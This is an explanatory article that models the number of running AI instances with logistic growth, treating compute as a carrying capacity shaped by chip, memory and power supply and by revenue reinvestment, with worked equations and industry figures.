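# Computing power as a carrying capacity that a growing AI population helps to expand

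## Logistic growth and the computing power that AI systems run on

Logistic growth starts out exponential and slows to a stop as a population nears a fixed limit, which biologists call the carrying capacity. They apply the model to populations such as microbes in a dish or deer in a forest. The model also fits artificial intelligence to some extent. Each instance, or running copy of an AI model, uses compute, the computing power of the chips available to train and run AI systems. The stock of compute therefore limits how many instances can run at once, much as food or space limits the size of a herd.

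The standard logistic model assumes a fixed carrying capacity, but companies keep adding chips. They buy some of these chips with money that AI systems have earned, and AI systems may later do part of the construction work. A capacity feedback is any process by which a larger population raises or lowers its own carrying capacity. Forecasts of the number of AI systems depend heavily on how strong this feedback is and how long it can last.

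### The logistic equation

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published the model in 1838. In modern notation it reads

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

where N is the size of the population, dN/dt is the speed at which N changes, r is the intrinsic growth rate and K is the carrying capacity. *Population Regulation and Stochasticity*, a chapter of an online ecology text, obtains the equation from an assumption about births and deaths: both rates, per head, change in a straight line as the population grows. If births fall and deaths rise with crowding, the gap between them shrinks in a straight line too, from r in an almost empty environment to zero at some population K. Multiplying that gap by N gives the equation.

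Here r is the growth rate per member when the population is far below its limit. The textbook publisher OpenStax defines K as the largest population that an environment can sustain indefinitely, while teaching notes from the University of British Columbia define it as the size at which the population produces just enough offspring to replace itself. Both common definitions give the same number in the equation. When N is much smaller than K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. When N equals K, the bracket is zero and growth stops. Above K, the bracket is negative and the population shrinks back toward K.

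The equation has an exact solution. Starting from N₀ members at time zero,

N(t) = K N₀ eʳᵗ / (K + N₀(eʳᵗ − 1))

which traces an S-shaped curve for any start well below K. The curve is steepest at K/2, its inflection point, where the population adds rK/4 members per unit of time. Up to that point each stretch of time adds more members than the one before, and afterwards fewer. The growth rate per head behaves differently, since it falls from the very beginning.

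A logistic population that starts at 1, with K = 100 and r = 1, reaches 50 when eᵗ = 99, at about t = 4.6. At t = 2 it is 6.9, close to the 7.4 that pure exponential growth would give. At t = 4.6 the logistic population is 50 and the exponential one is 99, and at t = 9.2 they are 99 and nearly 10,000. Raising K tenfold, to 1,000, delays the midpoint only from 4.6 to 6.9, because the time to the midpoint depends on the logarithm of K.

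The logistic curve closely fits the growth of laboratory cultures of two kinds of cell, with estimated r of 0.62 and 0.57, but such fits are uncommon outside the laboratory for anything but microorganisms, according to notes from the University of British Columbia. The mechanism does carry over to AI. *Bayesian hierarchical modelling for inferring genetic interactions in yeast* (2014) describes it as growth that slows as some critical resource, such as nutrients or space, becomes limiting. For AI instances, that resource is compute.

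### Carrying capacity when the population is software

For AI, K is the number of instances that the available compute can run, which is total compute divided by the compute one instance needs. *Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the same division to estimate how many copies of an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do virtually anything a human professional can) could exist when the first one arrives.

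Suppose the world has a million chips and each can run ten instances of a model. Then K is 10 million. If engineers halve the compute the model needs, each chip can run twenty instances and K doubles to 20 million without any new chips. But a larger model usually needs more compute per instance, so a company that switches to a bigger model may lower its own K. *Counting AGIs* reviews a 2024 forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who assumed that efficiency gains would roughly cancel the growth in model size and keep the cost of running the best models flat.

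*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) provides a measured figure for compute per instance. The study ran teams of AI agents (instances that work through a task over many steps) using a model with 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. About ten agents ran at once on each group of four Nvidia H200 chips, or 2.5 agents per chip. This was enough computing power that no agent had to wait, so the maximum number of agents per chip is probably higher. On one task, however, each agent also needed its own H100 chip to check its work. A team of 100 agents therefore occupied 40 H200s and 100 H100s for 12 hours, or 1.4 chips per agent instead of 0.4. Because compute per instance depends on the task as well as the model, K has no single value for a given stock of chips.

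*Counting AGIs* retraces one of the earlier estimates of how many copies of a real model could run at once. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, assumed that OpenAI could run GPT-4, its 2023 model, on all the compute that had trained it, about 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per second. He estimated that GPT-4 needed about 10¹² operations per token (a word or piece of a word), which gives 3 million tokens per second. At ten tokens per second for each copy, OpenAI could have run 300,000 copies.

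*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by the AI trends research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in autumn 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a unit used to add up different chips. About 44% of the stock, or 480,000, ran models for users, while the rest served training and experiments. K therefore depends on a third quantity, the share of compute that a company sets aside for running models, and K can change overnight if managers change that share.

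Epoch AI then estimates, from the chips and from usage figures, that GPT-5 produced around 19 trillion tokens a day. It converts tokens to workers in two ways. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, they produce about 240,000 tokens a day, so GPT-5's output equals that of some 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, which makes its output equal to that of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

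Most of the width of that interval comes from uncertainty about how much compute one "worker" takes, which is partly a matter of definition. Hardware contributes little. Epoch AI's range for the chip stock runs from 800,000 to 1.4 million, less than a factor of two, while its range for the number of workers spans a factor of 750. Trends in K are easier to defend than its level, as long as the definition of a worker stays the same.

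The growth rate r needs more care than K when the equation is applied to AI. The term rN assumes that the existing population produces its new members, as animals do. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, distinguish this "replicative" growth from "direct" growth, in which the existing population plays no part in making new members. They write about humanoid robots, which are built in factories and do not yet build one another. Most AI instances are similar, since a person or a scheduling program starts them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, nonetheless treat AI systems as a population that replicates through deployment, arguing that models whose behaviour leads to more copies become more common whether or not anything intends to reproduce.

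The choice has little effect on the long-run limit. If operators start instances at a base rate q, reduced as compute fills up, then dN/dt = q(1 − N/K). Growth has no exponential phase, so the curve is not S-shaped, but the population still levels off at K.

### Minutes to start a copy, years to build a data centre

An operator with free chips can add instances within minutes. Yuan, He and colleagues (2026), in *InstantInfer*, measured how long a model takes to be ready for requests after launch: around 50 seconds for models under 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds at about 70 billion and 300 seconds above 400 billion. Much of this time is software overhead. In *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters took 74.3 seconds to start. Loading the model took only 6.9 seconds, and compiling code and setting up the serving program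 took most of the rest. Yuan and colleagues' system shortens startup by a factor of up to 7.2. A running server can also handle several instances together, so the next one may not need a launch.

Adding new compute takes much longer. Among the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, it takes between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power capacity. One year is about 100,000 times as long as five minutes.

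A short calculation shows what this difference in speed does to the logistic model. Let K grow exponentially at a rate g instead of standing still, and let x = N/K be the share of the limit that the population fills. The logistic equation then becomes

dx/dt = x[r(1 − x) − g]

and, provided r is larger than g, x settles at 1 − g/r. The population never quite reaches its limit, but it follows at a constant proportional distance, and that distance equals the doubling time of N divided by the doubling time of K. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, which is a doubling every six months. If the number of instances could double in a day when chips are free, N would sit at about 99.5% of K. Even with a doubling time of a month it would sit at 83%.

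A population also tracks a limit that goes up and down. *Dynamics of a discrete population model with variable carrying capacity* (Dose, Jovanoski and colleagues, 2015) varies K by 10% around its average, as the seasons might, and compares populations with r = 1.2 and r = 5. Both followed the swings, but the faster-growing one stayed much closer to K. For swings this small, a linear approximation puts the slower population's swings at about 77% of the size of K's and the faster one's at about 98%. When K varies, the logistic equation rarely has an exact solution like the one for constant K, but *The logistic population model with slowly varying carrying capacity* (Shepherd and Stojkov, 2007) derives approximate formulas for slow changes that agree well with numerical results.

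A population can't keep up with its carrying capacity when conditions change faster than it can respond. In the calculation above, if g exceeds r, x falls towards zero and the population drops ever further behind. *Sustainable theory of a logistic model* (2016) examines a harsher case, in which the growth rate swings between positive and negative. The population reached its carrying capacity of 10 when the swings were slow but stayed near its starting size when they were fast.

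For AI, the more serious doubt is about demand. Start-up times set an upper bound on r, but how fast operators actually add instances also depends on how much work customers want done. Without enough demand, chips sit idle. N therefore stays close to K while there is more work than the available compute can do. Under that condition, r doesn't affect long-run growth, and the number of instances grows at the same rate as K. That rate is the growth rate of compute, plus the rate at which compute per instance falls, plus any growth from shifting chips from training to running models.

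### Four views of what moves the limit

The logistic model takes K as an input and doesn't explain what determines it. Dose and colleagues point out that resource managers often treat K as constant, but that this is unrealistic for humans because higher crop yields have allowed less land to feed more people. *Punctuated evolution due to delayed carrying capacity* (2009) offers a more general form, in which K is the sum of a part that is independent of the population and a part proportional to the population's size at some earlier time. The second part is positive if the population increases its own carrying capacity and negative if it reduces it.

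Four views of AI compute differ over which of these parts matters and how long it keeps growing. In the outside-supply view, chip factories, electricity and other inputs set K, and the number of AI systems has little influence on it. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, cites an industry report that names power delivery as the bottleneck. In the revenue view, customers pay for what instances do and companies spend the money on more chips, so a larger N pays for a larger K. The AI-labour view concerns a later stage, when AI systems would themselves design chips and build and run the factories and data centres. Zaccone and colleagues model this for robots and call it hypothetical. In the fourth view, investors may build more compute than customers will pay to use, so that spending collapses and K stops growing or falls. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch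 coming?*, whether there is a bubble depends largely on whether demand will be sufficient.

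## The view that outside supply limits AI computing power

AI companies depend on industries they do not run to get more compute. Utilities generate electricity and connect data centres to the grid, a few firms make memory chips, and even fewer can manufacture advanced processors. In the outside-supply view, these industries expand more slowly than demand for AI grows. The carrying capacity, K, still rises, but only at the pace of the slowest industry, regardless of how many AI systems are running or how much they earn.

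### Lead times for chips, memory and power

Much of the case for this view depends on lead times, the delays between planning a project and using what it produces. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how these delays lengthen as one company's investment in compute grows.

| Investment in compute | What the company needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
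| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Small orders for computing power can be filled with existing chips and buildings, but large ones require new capacity. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, produced 1 to 2 million H100s in 2024, while a $300 billion investment might require tens or hundreds of millions of chips. TSMC could meet part of such an order by upgrading its factories, but even that takes about two years. ASML, the Dutch firm that supplies much of the equipment, needs 12 to 18 months to deliver it, and TSMC then has to install it and increase production. The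 largest American power plants have taken two to six years to build.

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times, though later in the same article it suggests eight months, or possibly four. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and, judging by its spending, that stock was growing about 2.2 times a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to push the date to about 2035.

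Epoch AI's argument requires cautious investors as well as long waits, since a company could otherwise make up for a wait by ordering earlier. Returns on such large sums are hard to predict, so investors look at the results of one stage of spending before they pay for the next. Suppose that a company always orders in proportion to the compute it already runs, and that instant delivery would let its stock grow 2.2 times a year. With a delivery delay of L years, the continuous growth rate λ solves λ = 0.79 exp(−λL), because each delivery reflects the company's size L years earlier. Growth falls to about 1.6 times a year with a one-year delay, 1.45 times with two years and 1.3 times with four and a half. A company that orders for the size it expects to reach would escape most of this slowdown, so the forecast depends on how willing investors are to commit money before seeing results.

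Memory makers say they are already short of capacity. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind built from stacked memory chips and placed next to the processor. In March 2026 Chey Tae-won, chairman of the group that controls the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix, told reporters that the supply of wafers, the silicon discs that chips are made on, was more than 20% below demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026). He expected the gap to last until about 2030 because "securing additional wafers takes at least four to five years", according to TweakTown's *Sound the alarm, DRAM shortage and memory crisis could last until 2030* (2026).

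SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, repeated the forecast in August and said he saw no sign of oversupply, because demand from AI customers remained strong, the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *SK海力士CEO：内存芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026). The company again forecast a shortage until 2030 in October, when it announced record quarterly revenue of $78.3 billion, according to Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026).

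A memory maker profits when customers expect scarcity, so these forecasts deserve some skepticism. Its contracts are better evidence because buyers have committed to them. According to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026), long-term agreements already cover more than half of SK Hynix's production capacity for 2027 and 2028. But supply can grow fast during a shortage. If supply stays 20% below demand until 2030, as Chey expects, it will grow as fast as demand.

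The standard reference on electricity is *Energy and AI* (2025), by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. The IEA projected that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from about 415 in 2024. That is growth of about 15% a year, or a doubling every five years, whereas Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute more than doubled between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The grid changes even more slowly. The IEA estimated that a new transmission line in advanced economies takes four to eight years to build, and that grid problems could delay about a fifth of planned data centre projects. The industry report that Lovely cites goes further and calls power delivery the bottleneck. The IEA's projection is weaker evidence for a limit than it first appears, because it covers data centres of every kind and forecasts how much electricity they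 will use, not the most that utilities could supply.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, also forecasts "appreciable slowing in 2027+", but in AI progress, not in the supply of chips or power. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, he mentions a batch of new compute due to arrive as one reason why 2026 would be hard to interpret. His argument concerns how much AI improves with more compute. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that halving a language model's remaining error takes about a million times as much compute. This could weaken the reason for expanding the chip supply, since customers may not pay much more for models that improve slowly.

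### How a limit follows from supply

A consumer–resource model tracks a population and the resource it uses, so that the limit follows from supply. *Stability and feasibility of Microbial Consumer-Resource Model* (2026) traces the standard version to papers that the American ecologist Robert MacArthur published in 1969 and 1970. For one consumer and one resource, the equations are

dR/dt = R(g(1 − R/S) − aN)

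dN/dt = N(eaR − m)

where R is the amount of the resource and N the number of consumers. If nothing eats it, the resource regrows logistically towards its own ceiling S, and g is now the rate of that regrowth. The number a measures how quickly each consumer takes the resource, e is the number of new consumers that each unit supports, and m is the cost of keeping a consumer going. When eaR is below m, consumers can't cover their maintenance and the population shrinks.

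MacArthur assumed that the resource adjusts much faster than the population does. The resource then stays close to the level at which regrowth and consumption balance, so dR/dt is about zero and R = S(1 − aN/g). Putting this into the second equation gives

dN/dt = N(eaS − m − (ea²S/g)N)

Growth per head now falls in a straight line as N rises, which makes this a logistic equation with

r = eaS − m

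K = (g/a)(1 − m/(eaS))

Both r and K depend on the supply S. If S is twice the break-even level m/(ea), at which consumers can only just sustain themselves, then r equals m and K is half of g/a. Doubling S again triples r to 3m but raises K by only half, to three quarters of g/a. K cannot exceed g/a however large S becomes, because beyond a certain point the resource's regrowth rate limits the population more than its ceiling does.

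*Dynamical persistence in resource-consumer models* (2020) shows that, with many consumers and many resources, the same substitution gives the Lotka–Volterra equations, the standard model of competing species. Training runs and instances that serve customers compete in this way because both use the same chips.

The substitution fails if N is larger than g/a, because the formula for R then gives a negative amount of resource. *Environmental engineering is an emergent feature of diverse ecosystems* (2017) points out that consumers in MacArthur's equations can use up a resource completely. According to *Direct competition results from strong competition for limited resource* (2012), the simpler competition model is valid only while no resource runs out, and there is no easy way to tell in advance whether one will.

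The total supply of computing power, S, changes much more slowly than the number of AI instances, but R, the part of the supply unused at a given moment, changes as soon as an instance starts or stops. A logistic equation can therefore describe a period short enough for S to stay roughly constant. Over several years S grows, and r and K change with it.

MacArthur's resource also regrows from itself, as grass does, whereas electricity arrives from outside. *Stability and feasibility of Microbial Consumer-Resource Model* covers this case too, using the example of a chemostat, a laboratory vessel with a steady inflow of nutrients. In the simplest version the resource arrives at a constant rate s, a fraction w of it drains away per unit of time, and consumers take the rest:

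dR/dt = s − wR − aNR

The population then levels off at K = es/m − w/a. Growth per head no longer falls exactly linearly as the population grows, so the curve is only roughly logistic. K no longer has a ceiling at g/a, and when little of the resource drains away, doubling the inflow about doubles K. This version fits the outside-supply view better because the population does not affect the inflow s.

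### Mallet's case against treating K as basic

The evolutionary biologist James Mallet objects to the habit of starting from K. Verhulst wrote growth per head as r − αN, where α measures how much each extra member slows the growth of the rest, so growth stops when N = r/α. In *The struggle for existence*, Mallet (2012) attributes the switch to K to historical accident: the American biologist Raymond Pearl used K because it helped him fit curves to data, and a 1953 textbook then identified it with the carrying capacity of the land. The two forms are the same equation, but Mallet argues that the version with K misleads people by suggesting that the environment fixes K and that r only determines how soon a population gets there.

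Derivations from births and deaths, from energy or from the flow of matter all give an equilibrium that depends on r, as MacArthur's model does. Ecologists easily forget this, as a puzzle in Mallet's paper shows. If hunters remove a constant fraction μ of a logistic population, it settles at K(r − μ)/r, which is 20% below K when r is 1 and μ is 0.2. A colleague whom Mallet quotes says most ecologists would expect the population to settle at K as before, only more slowly.

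The mistake carries over to AI whenever running costs change. In the example above, S is twice the break-even level. If higher electricity prices raise the maintenance cost m by half, r and K both fall by half, although S is the same. An analyst who lowered r but kept K constant would wrongly forecast a slower approach to the old limit.

Pearl's own forecast failed for a related reason. He fitted the logistic curve to the population of the United States and predicted that it would level off at 197 million, a number it passed in the 1960s. The fitted curve did not show what the limit depended on, so he could not see from it that the limit could move. The phrase "carrying capacity" may encourage people to treat such limits as fixed. Sayre, in *The Genesis, History, and Limits of Carrying Capacity*, finds the phrase's earliest use around 1840 in international shipping, as a property of manufactured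 objects, and a ship's capacity does stay the same from one voyage to the next.

Mallet also has a model in which the number of places is fixed, as it seems to be for AI instances running on chips. Birds nest in T boxes. Each bird has young at rate b and dies at rate d, and each young bird flies to a random box and survives only if the box is empty. The population settles at T(b − d)/b, so even here K is below the number of boxes. If instances started at twenty times the rate at which they stopped, they would fill 95% of the places by the same formula. Scheduling software fills more than that because it sends new instances straight to free chips. Over a few months, then, K for AI is close to the number of places on the chips, and Mallet's objection matters little. It matters over several years, when prices and costs affect how many chips companies buy.

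### Electricity, chips and the scarcest input

Electricity and chips limit an AI population in different ways. An instance uses up electricity, so the limit is the rate of supply. If data centres can draw P watts and each instance needs p watts, at most P/p instances can run at once, and this maximum falls as soon as P does. An instance only occupies a chip, which becomes free when the instance stops. *Coupling-induced oscillations in two intrinsically quiescent populations* (2015) describes species "utilizing (or occupying)" a common resource and uses the same equations for both cases. For AI compute it helps to separate them, because chips accumulate and wear out.

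Let factories make B chips a year and let a fraction δ of the stock C fail or become obsolete each year. Then

dC/dt = B − δC

and the stock settles at B/δ, which is annual output multiplied by a chip's average life. Factories that made 10 million chips a year, each lasting five years on average, would build up a stock of 50 million. From a standing start the stock would reach about 32 million after five years and 43 million after ten. So the stock can keep growing for years after chip factories stop expanding, though more and more slowly. A shortage of power has no such grace period, since a chip without electricity runs nothing.

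An instance needs all of these inputs together, so K is the smallest of the separate limits:

K = min(P/p, C/h, M/q)

where h is the number of processors that an instance needs, M is the stock of high-bandwidth memory and q is the memory that an instance needs. Suppose that factories have supplied a million processors, that there is enough memory for 800,000 of them and enough power for 1.2 million, and that each complete chip runs ten instances. K is 8 million. Extra power or extra processors would add nothing. A quarter more memory would raise K to 10 million, and then processors would be the limit.

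An input that is plentiful today can soon become the limit if its supply grows slowly. If there were twice as much power as the chips needed, and power grew 15% a year while chips grew 50%, power would become the scarce input after about 2.6 years. Current surpluses are a poor guide to which input will be scarce in 2030. The scarce input can also differ between countries. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses its own Ascend chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. American export controls keep the leading chips from Chinese buyers, so advanced chips are probably scarcer than power in China.

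### A limit that rises in a pulse

If outside industries raise the limit on their own schedule, a forecaster can write K as a function of time. Meyer and Ausubel (1999), in *Carrying capacity*, did this for human populations. Their idea was that people invent technologies which lift the limit, and that each technology spreads along an S-shaped curve of its own, so K rises in a logistic pulse from one level to another. One way to write such a limit is

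K(t) = K₁ + K₂/(1 + exp(−v(t − t₀)))

where K₁ is the old limit, K₂ the amount that the new technology adds, t₀ the midpoint of the change and v its speed. The population still follows the logistic equation, with K(t) in place of a constant. If the pulse comes late, the population levels off near K₁ and then grows a second time towards K₁ + K₂. If the pulse comes early, the two waves merge into one long rise.

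Meyer and Ausubel applied the model to England and Japan, each with two pulses of population growth and one change in the limit, and concluded that the examples appear to verify it. This is a weak test, because a curve with two levels, a midpoint and a speed can fit almost any history with two waves of growth, whatever caused them. The fit also can't show that the cause came from outside. A growing population may have prompted people to invent the technologies or supplied the workers who spread them, in which case K would depend on N.

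Memory production may produce a pulse of this kind. Samsung expects its next large factory in Pyeongtaek to start by 2028, and Micron expects the first output from a $9.6 billion plant for high-bandwidth memory in Hiroshima no earlier than that year. Suppose that such plants, together with new power and processors, raised K from 10 million instances to 100 million, with a midpoint in 2030 and most of the rise within five years. The number of instances would follow K closely and grow by about 36% a year at the midpoint. Growth would then slow until a new technology or wave of construction began another pulse.

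### How far high prices bring in new supply

The main objection to the outside-supply view is that shortages raise prices, which leads producers to make more and buyers to use less. Several of these responses have occurred in the memory market since 2025, at different speeds.

Diversion came first, as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron moved production from ordinary memory for phones and computers to high-bandwidth memory for AI chips. In February 2026 the research firm Gartner projected that combined prices of ordinary memory and solid-state drives would rise 130% by the end of the year, and that shipments would fall 10.4% for personal computers and 8.4% for smartphones, as Tom's Hardware reported. AI companies gained memory by outbidding other buyers, so K could rise faster than the world's memory output. Diversion is limited because manufacturers can switch a given production line only once,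 and it may stop before they have switched every line. Chey warned that focusing too much on high-bandwidth memory would cause shortages of the ordinary kind, and TweakTown reported that SK Hynix intends to stay in the consumer market.

New factories take much longer. Apart from the Samsung and Micron plants, SK Hynix is building a $13 billion site at Cheongju, South Korea, and aims to finish it at the end of 2027. The site will package and test high-bandwidth memory, but will not make the wafers that Chey described as the scarce item. He also said that building abroad would take just as long. High prices have clearly led manufacturers to plan more capacity, but little of it exists yet.

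Data centres have gone up faster than the lead times alone would suggest. xAI built its first Colossus site, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, compared with a typical one to two years. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record is therefore growing about 2.3-fold a year, while the IEA's growth figure for all data centres together is 15%. Both figures can be right because the largest site is a small part of the total and can grow much faster than the whole for a time. Some large projects are slower, such as Meta's Hyperion site, which was planned for more than 1.5 gigawatts and had an expected lead time of four to five years.

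Epoch AI's lead-time article predicted a slowdown soon, but the record for site power showed none by September 2026. This doesn't yet show that the prediction was wrong, because sites that opened in 2026 began construction around 2024, when projects were smaller. Delays to the largest projects would appear only in later figures.

Companies can also get more computing out of each watt. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, growing about 3.3-fold a year. Dividing this by the growth in site power implies that compute per watt grows about 1.4-fold a year. If data centre electricity grew only at the IEA's 15% and this improvement continued, compute would still grow about 1.6-fold a year and double in 17 months. It would grow faster if AI's share of data centre electricity also rose, which is possible. At these rates, electricity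 would slow the growth of AI compute considerably but would not come close to stopping it.

Better algorithms (methods of training and running models) add to this effect. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* argues, in reply to Ord, that algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by about three each year and better hardware by 1.4. Together, these give a tenfold increase every 1.6 years even if spending on AI stays at a constant share of the economy. The argument is strong for model quality but weaker for the carrying capacity K, because companies may put the savings into larger models or longer reasoning.

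Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's expansion found that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. This supports the outside-supply view for the next few years, since a company with ample funds still has to wait for wafers and grid connections. However, the long-term memory contracts weaken Epoch AI's argument for a slowdown, which requires customers to wait for the returns from 2026 before committing to more purchases. Some have already committed to buy memory in 2027 and 2028.

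The contracts also weaken the claim that supply grows independently of AI revenue. Memory makers put nearly all new investment into high-bandwidth memory, where AI customers provide the highest margins. Those customers' spending raises the limit on memory, but new capacity arrives two to five years after the decision to build it.

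## The view that AI revenue pays for more computing power

Chip makers and utilities add capacity when buyers can pay for it. In the revenue view, a growing share of the buyers' money comes from customers paying for AI.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, argues in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that compute brings in revenue, which then pays for more compute. She measures OpenAI's compute by the power capacity of its data centres, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, grew from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion, or about $10 billion per gigawatt in all three years. Friar wrote that revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that OpenAI would have gained customers faster with more of it.

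Her argument depends on compute being scarce, because otherwise adding more wouldn't bring in more revenue. In October 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or more than two million a year, and that customers use the capacity almost as fast as Amazon adds it (IT Masters Mag, 2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stated in the prospectus for its share sale that autumn that customers had consistently wanted more than its compute could supply (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

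Executives who are raising or spending large sums have reason to describe demand as strong, so prices are better evidence of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which would be hard to explain if many chips were idle.

### A limit that grows with the population

The American mathematical biologist Joel Cohen published a model of this kind of feedback in the journal *Science* in 1995. He wrote about human populations and took up an idea of the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French philosopher who expected human ingenuity to keep raising the limits on population. The Condorcet–Cohen model consists of two equations:

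dN/dt = rN(K − N)

dK/dt = c · dN/dt

The feedback strength c is the number of units of capacity added for each unit added to the population. The growth of N depends on the number of free places, K − N, whereas in Verhulst's equation it depends on the share of places that are free. So r is a different quantity here, the growth rate per member for each free place.

The second equation means that K = K₀ + c(N − N₀), where K₀ and N₀ are the starting values. Putting this into the first gives

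dN/dt = r(1 − c)N(K* − N), with K* = (K₀ − cN₀)/(1 − c)

If c is below 1, this is again a logistic equation, with K* as its limit. With K₀ = 100, N₀ = 10 and c = 0.8, the population levels off at 460 instead of 100. The population begins with 90 free places. Filling them creates 72 more, filling those creates about 58, and so on, until the population has added 450 members to its original 10.

When c = 1, each new member adds one place and takes one, so the number of free places stays at 90 and the population grows exponentially at the rate 90r. When c is above 1, the number of free places increases as the population grows, so growth per head keeps rising and the solution reaches infinity in a finite time. With c = 1.2 and r = 0.01 a year, that takes about 4.3 years. No real population can become infinite, so at least one of the model's assumptions must fail before then.

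These results depend on the form of the growth equation. Suppose that the same feedback rule applies to the usual equation, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K). At c = 1 the growth equation becomes

dN/dt = 90rN/(90 + N)

and once N is much larger than 90, the population adds about 90r members per unit of time, which is linear growth. Above c = 1, growth per head settles at r(1 − 1/c), so the population grows exponentially and never diverges. With c = 1.2 it ends up growing at only a sixth of r.

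| Feedback strength | Growth depends on the number of free places | Growth depends on the share of places that are free |
|---|---|---|
| c below 1 | Levels off at K* | Levels off at K* |
| c equal to 1 | Exponential | Roughly linear |
| c above 1 | Infinite in finite time | Exponential |

The usual equation suits AI instances better than Cohen's, which sets no maximum on growth per head. An operator needs some minimum time to start a copy, however many chips are free, so growth per head is limited. A forecaster who estimates that c is above 1 therefore cannot conclude from that alone that the number of AI systems will explode.

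A feedback strength above 1 also may not last. Cohen considered a version in which c = L/N, so each new member adds less capacity than the one before and K grows with the logarithm of N. If L is 100 and the other numbers are as before, c starts at 10, falls to 1 when the population reaches 100, and is about 0.2 when growth stops at about 489. Growth per head rises at first, so an observer at that stage could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

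Cohen's rule adds capacity once, when the population grows, but an AI instance earns money for as long as customers use it. The revenue view therefore needs an equation in which the rate of building capacity depends on how much compute is already earning money.

### How much compute revenue alone could buy

Let K be measured in gigawatts. Each gigawatt earns v dollars a year, the company spends a share s of its revenue on new compute, a gigawatt costs p dollars, and δ is again the fraction of the stock lost each year. Revenue is then vK, which buys svK/p new gigawatts a year, and δK disappears. So

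dK/dt = (s·v/p − δ)K

This is the reinvestment equation. Capacity grows exponentially if sv is greater than pδ and shrinks if it is smaller.

The feedback strength, sv/(pδ), is the number of new gigawatts that a gigawatt earns enough to buy over its average life of 1/δ years. If this number is above 1, the stock more than replaces itself, and if it is below 1, the stock can grow only with money from elsewhere.

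On Friar's figures, v is about $10 billion. The price p is harder to establish because OpenAI mostly rents its compute, but the rent is a starting point. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during the year and averaged about 1.1, so a gigawatt cost roughly $14 billion a year to rent. The purchase price must be well above that, since an owner needs several years of rent to recover it. Five years of rent would come to about $70 billion, part of which covers the owner's electricity, upkeep and profit. For a rough calculation, it is reasonable to assume a price of $40 billion per gigawatt and an average life of five years, which makes δ 0.2.

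At these values, if OpenAI had spent all its revenue on compute, capacity would have grown by 10/40 − 0.2, or 5% a year. If it had spent 80%, capacity would not have grown at all. Capacity in fact tripled. For revenue alone to triple capacity every year, OpenAI would have to earn about $52 billion a year per gigawatt, five times what Friar reported.

In 2025 OpenAI added 1.3 gigawatts of computing power, and replacing worn-out equipment would have taken another 0.2. Together these would have cost about $61 billion at the assumed price. OpenAI's revenue that year was about $13 billion, so at least $48 billion, or four-fifths of the total, had to come from outside capital. Even if a gigawatt cost only $14 billion to buy, the same as one year's rent, outside capital would still have had to cover nearly 40% of the total.

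Most of this outside capital never passed through OpenAI. The data centre owners paid for the hardware and rented it to OpenAI, whose revenue of $13 billion covered only about 80% of the $16 billion rent.

Growth in gigawatts understates the growth in the number of AI instances, because compute per watt also rose. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's stock of computing power grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

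### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and spend

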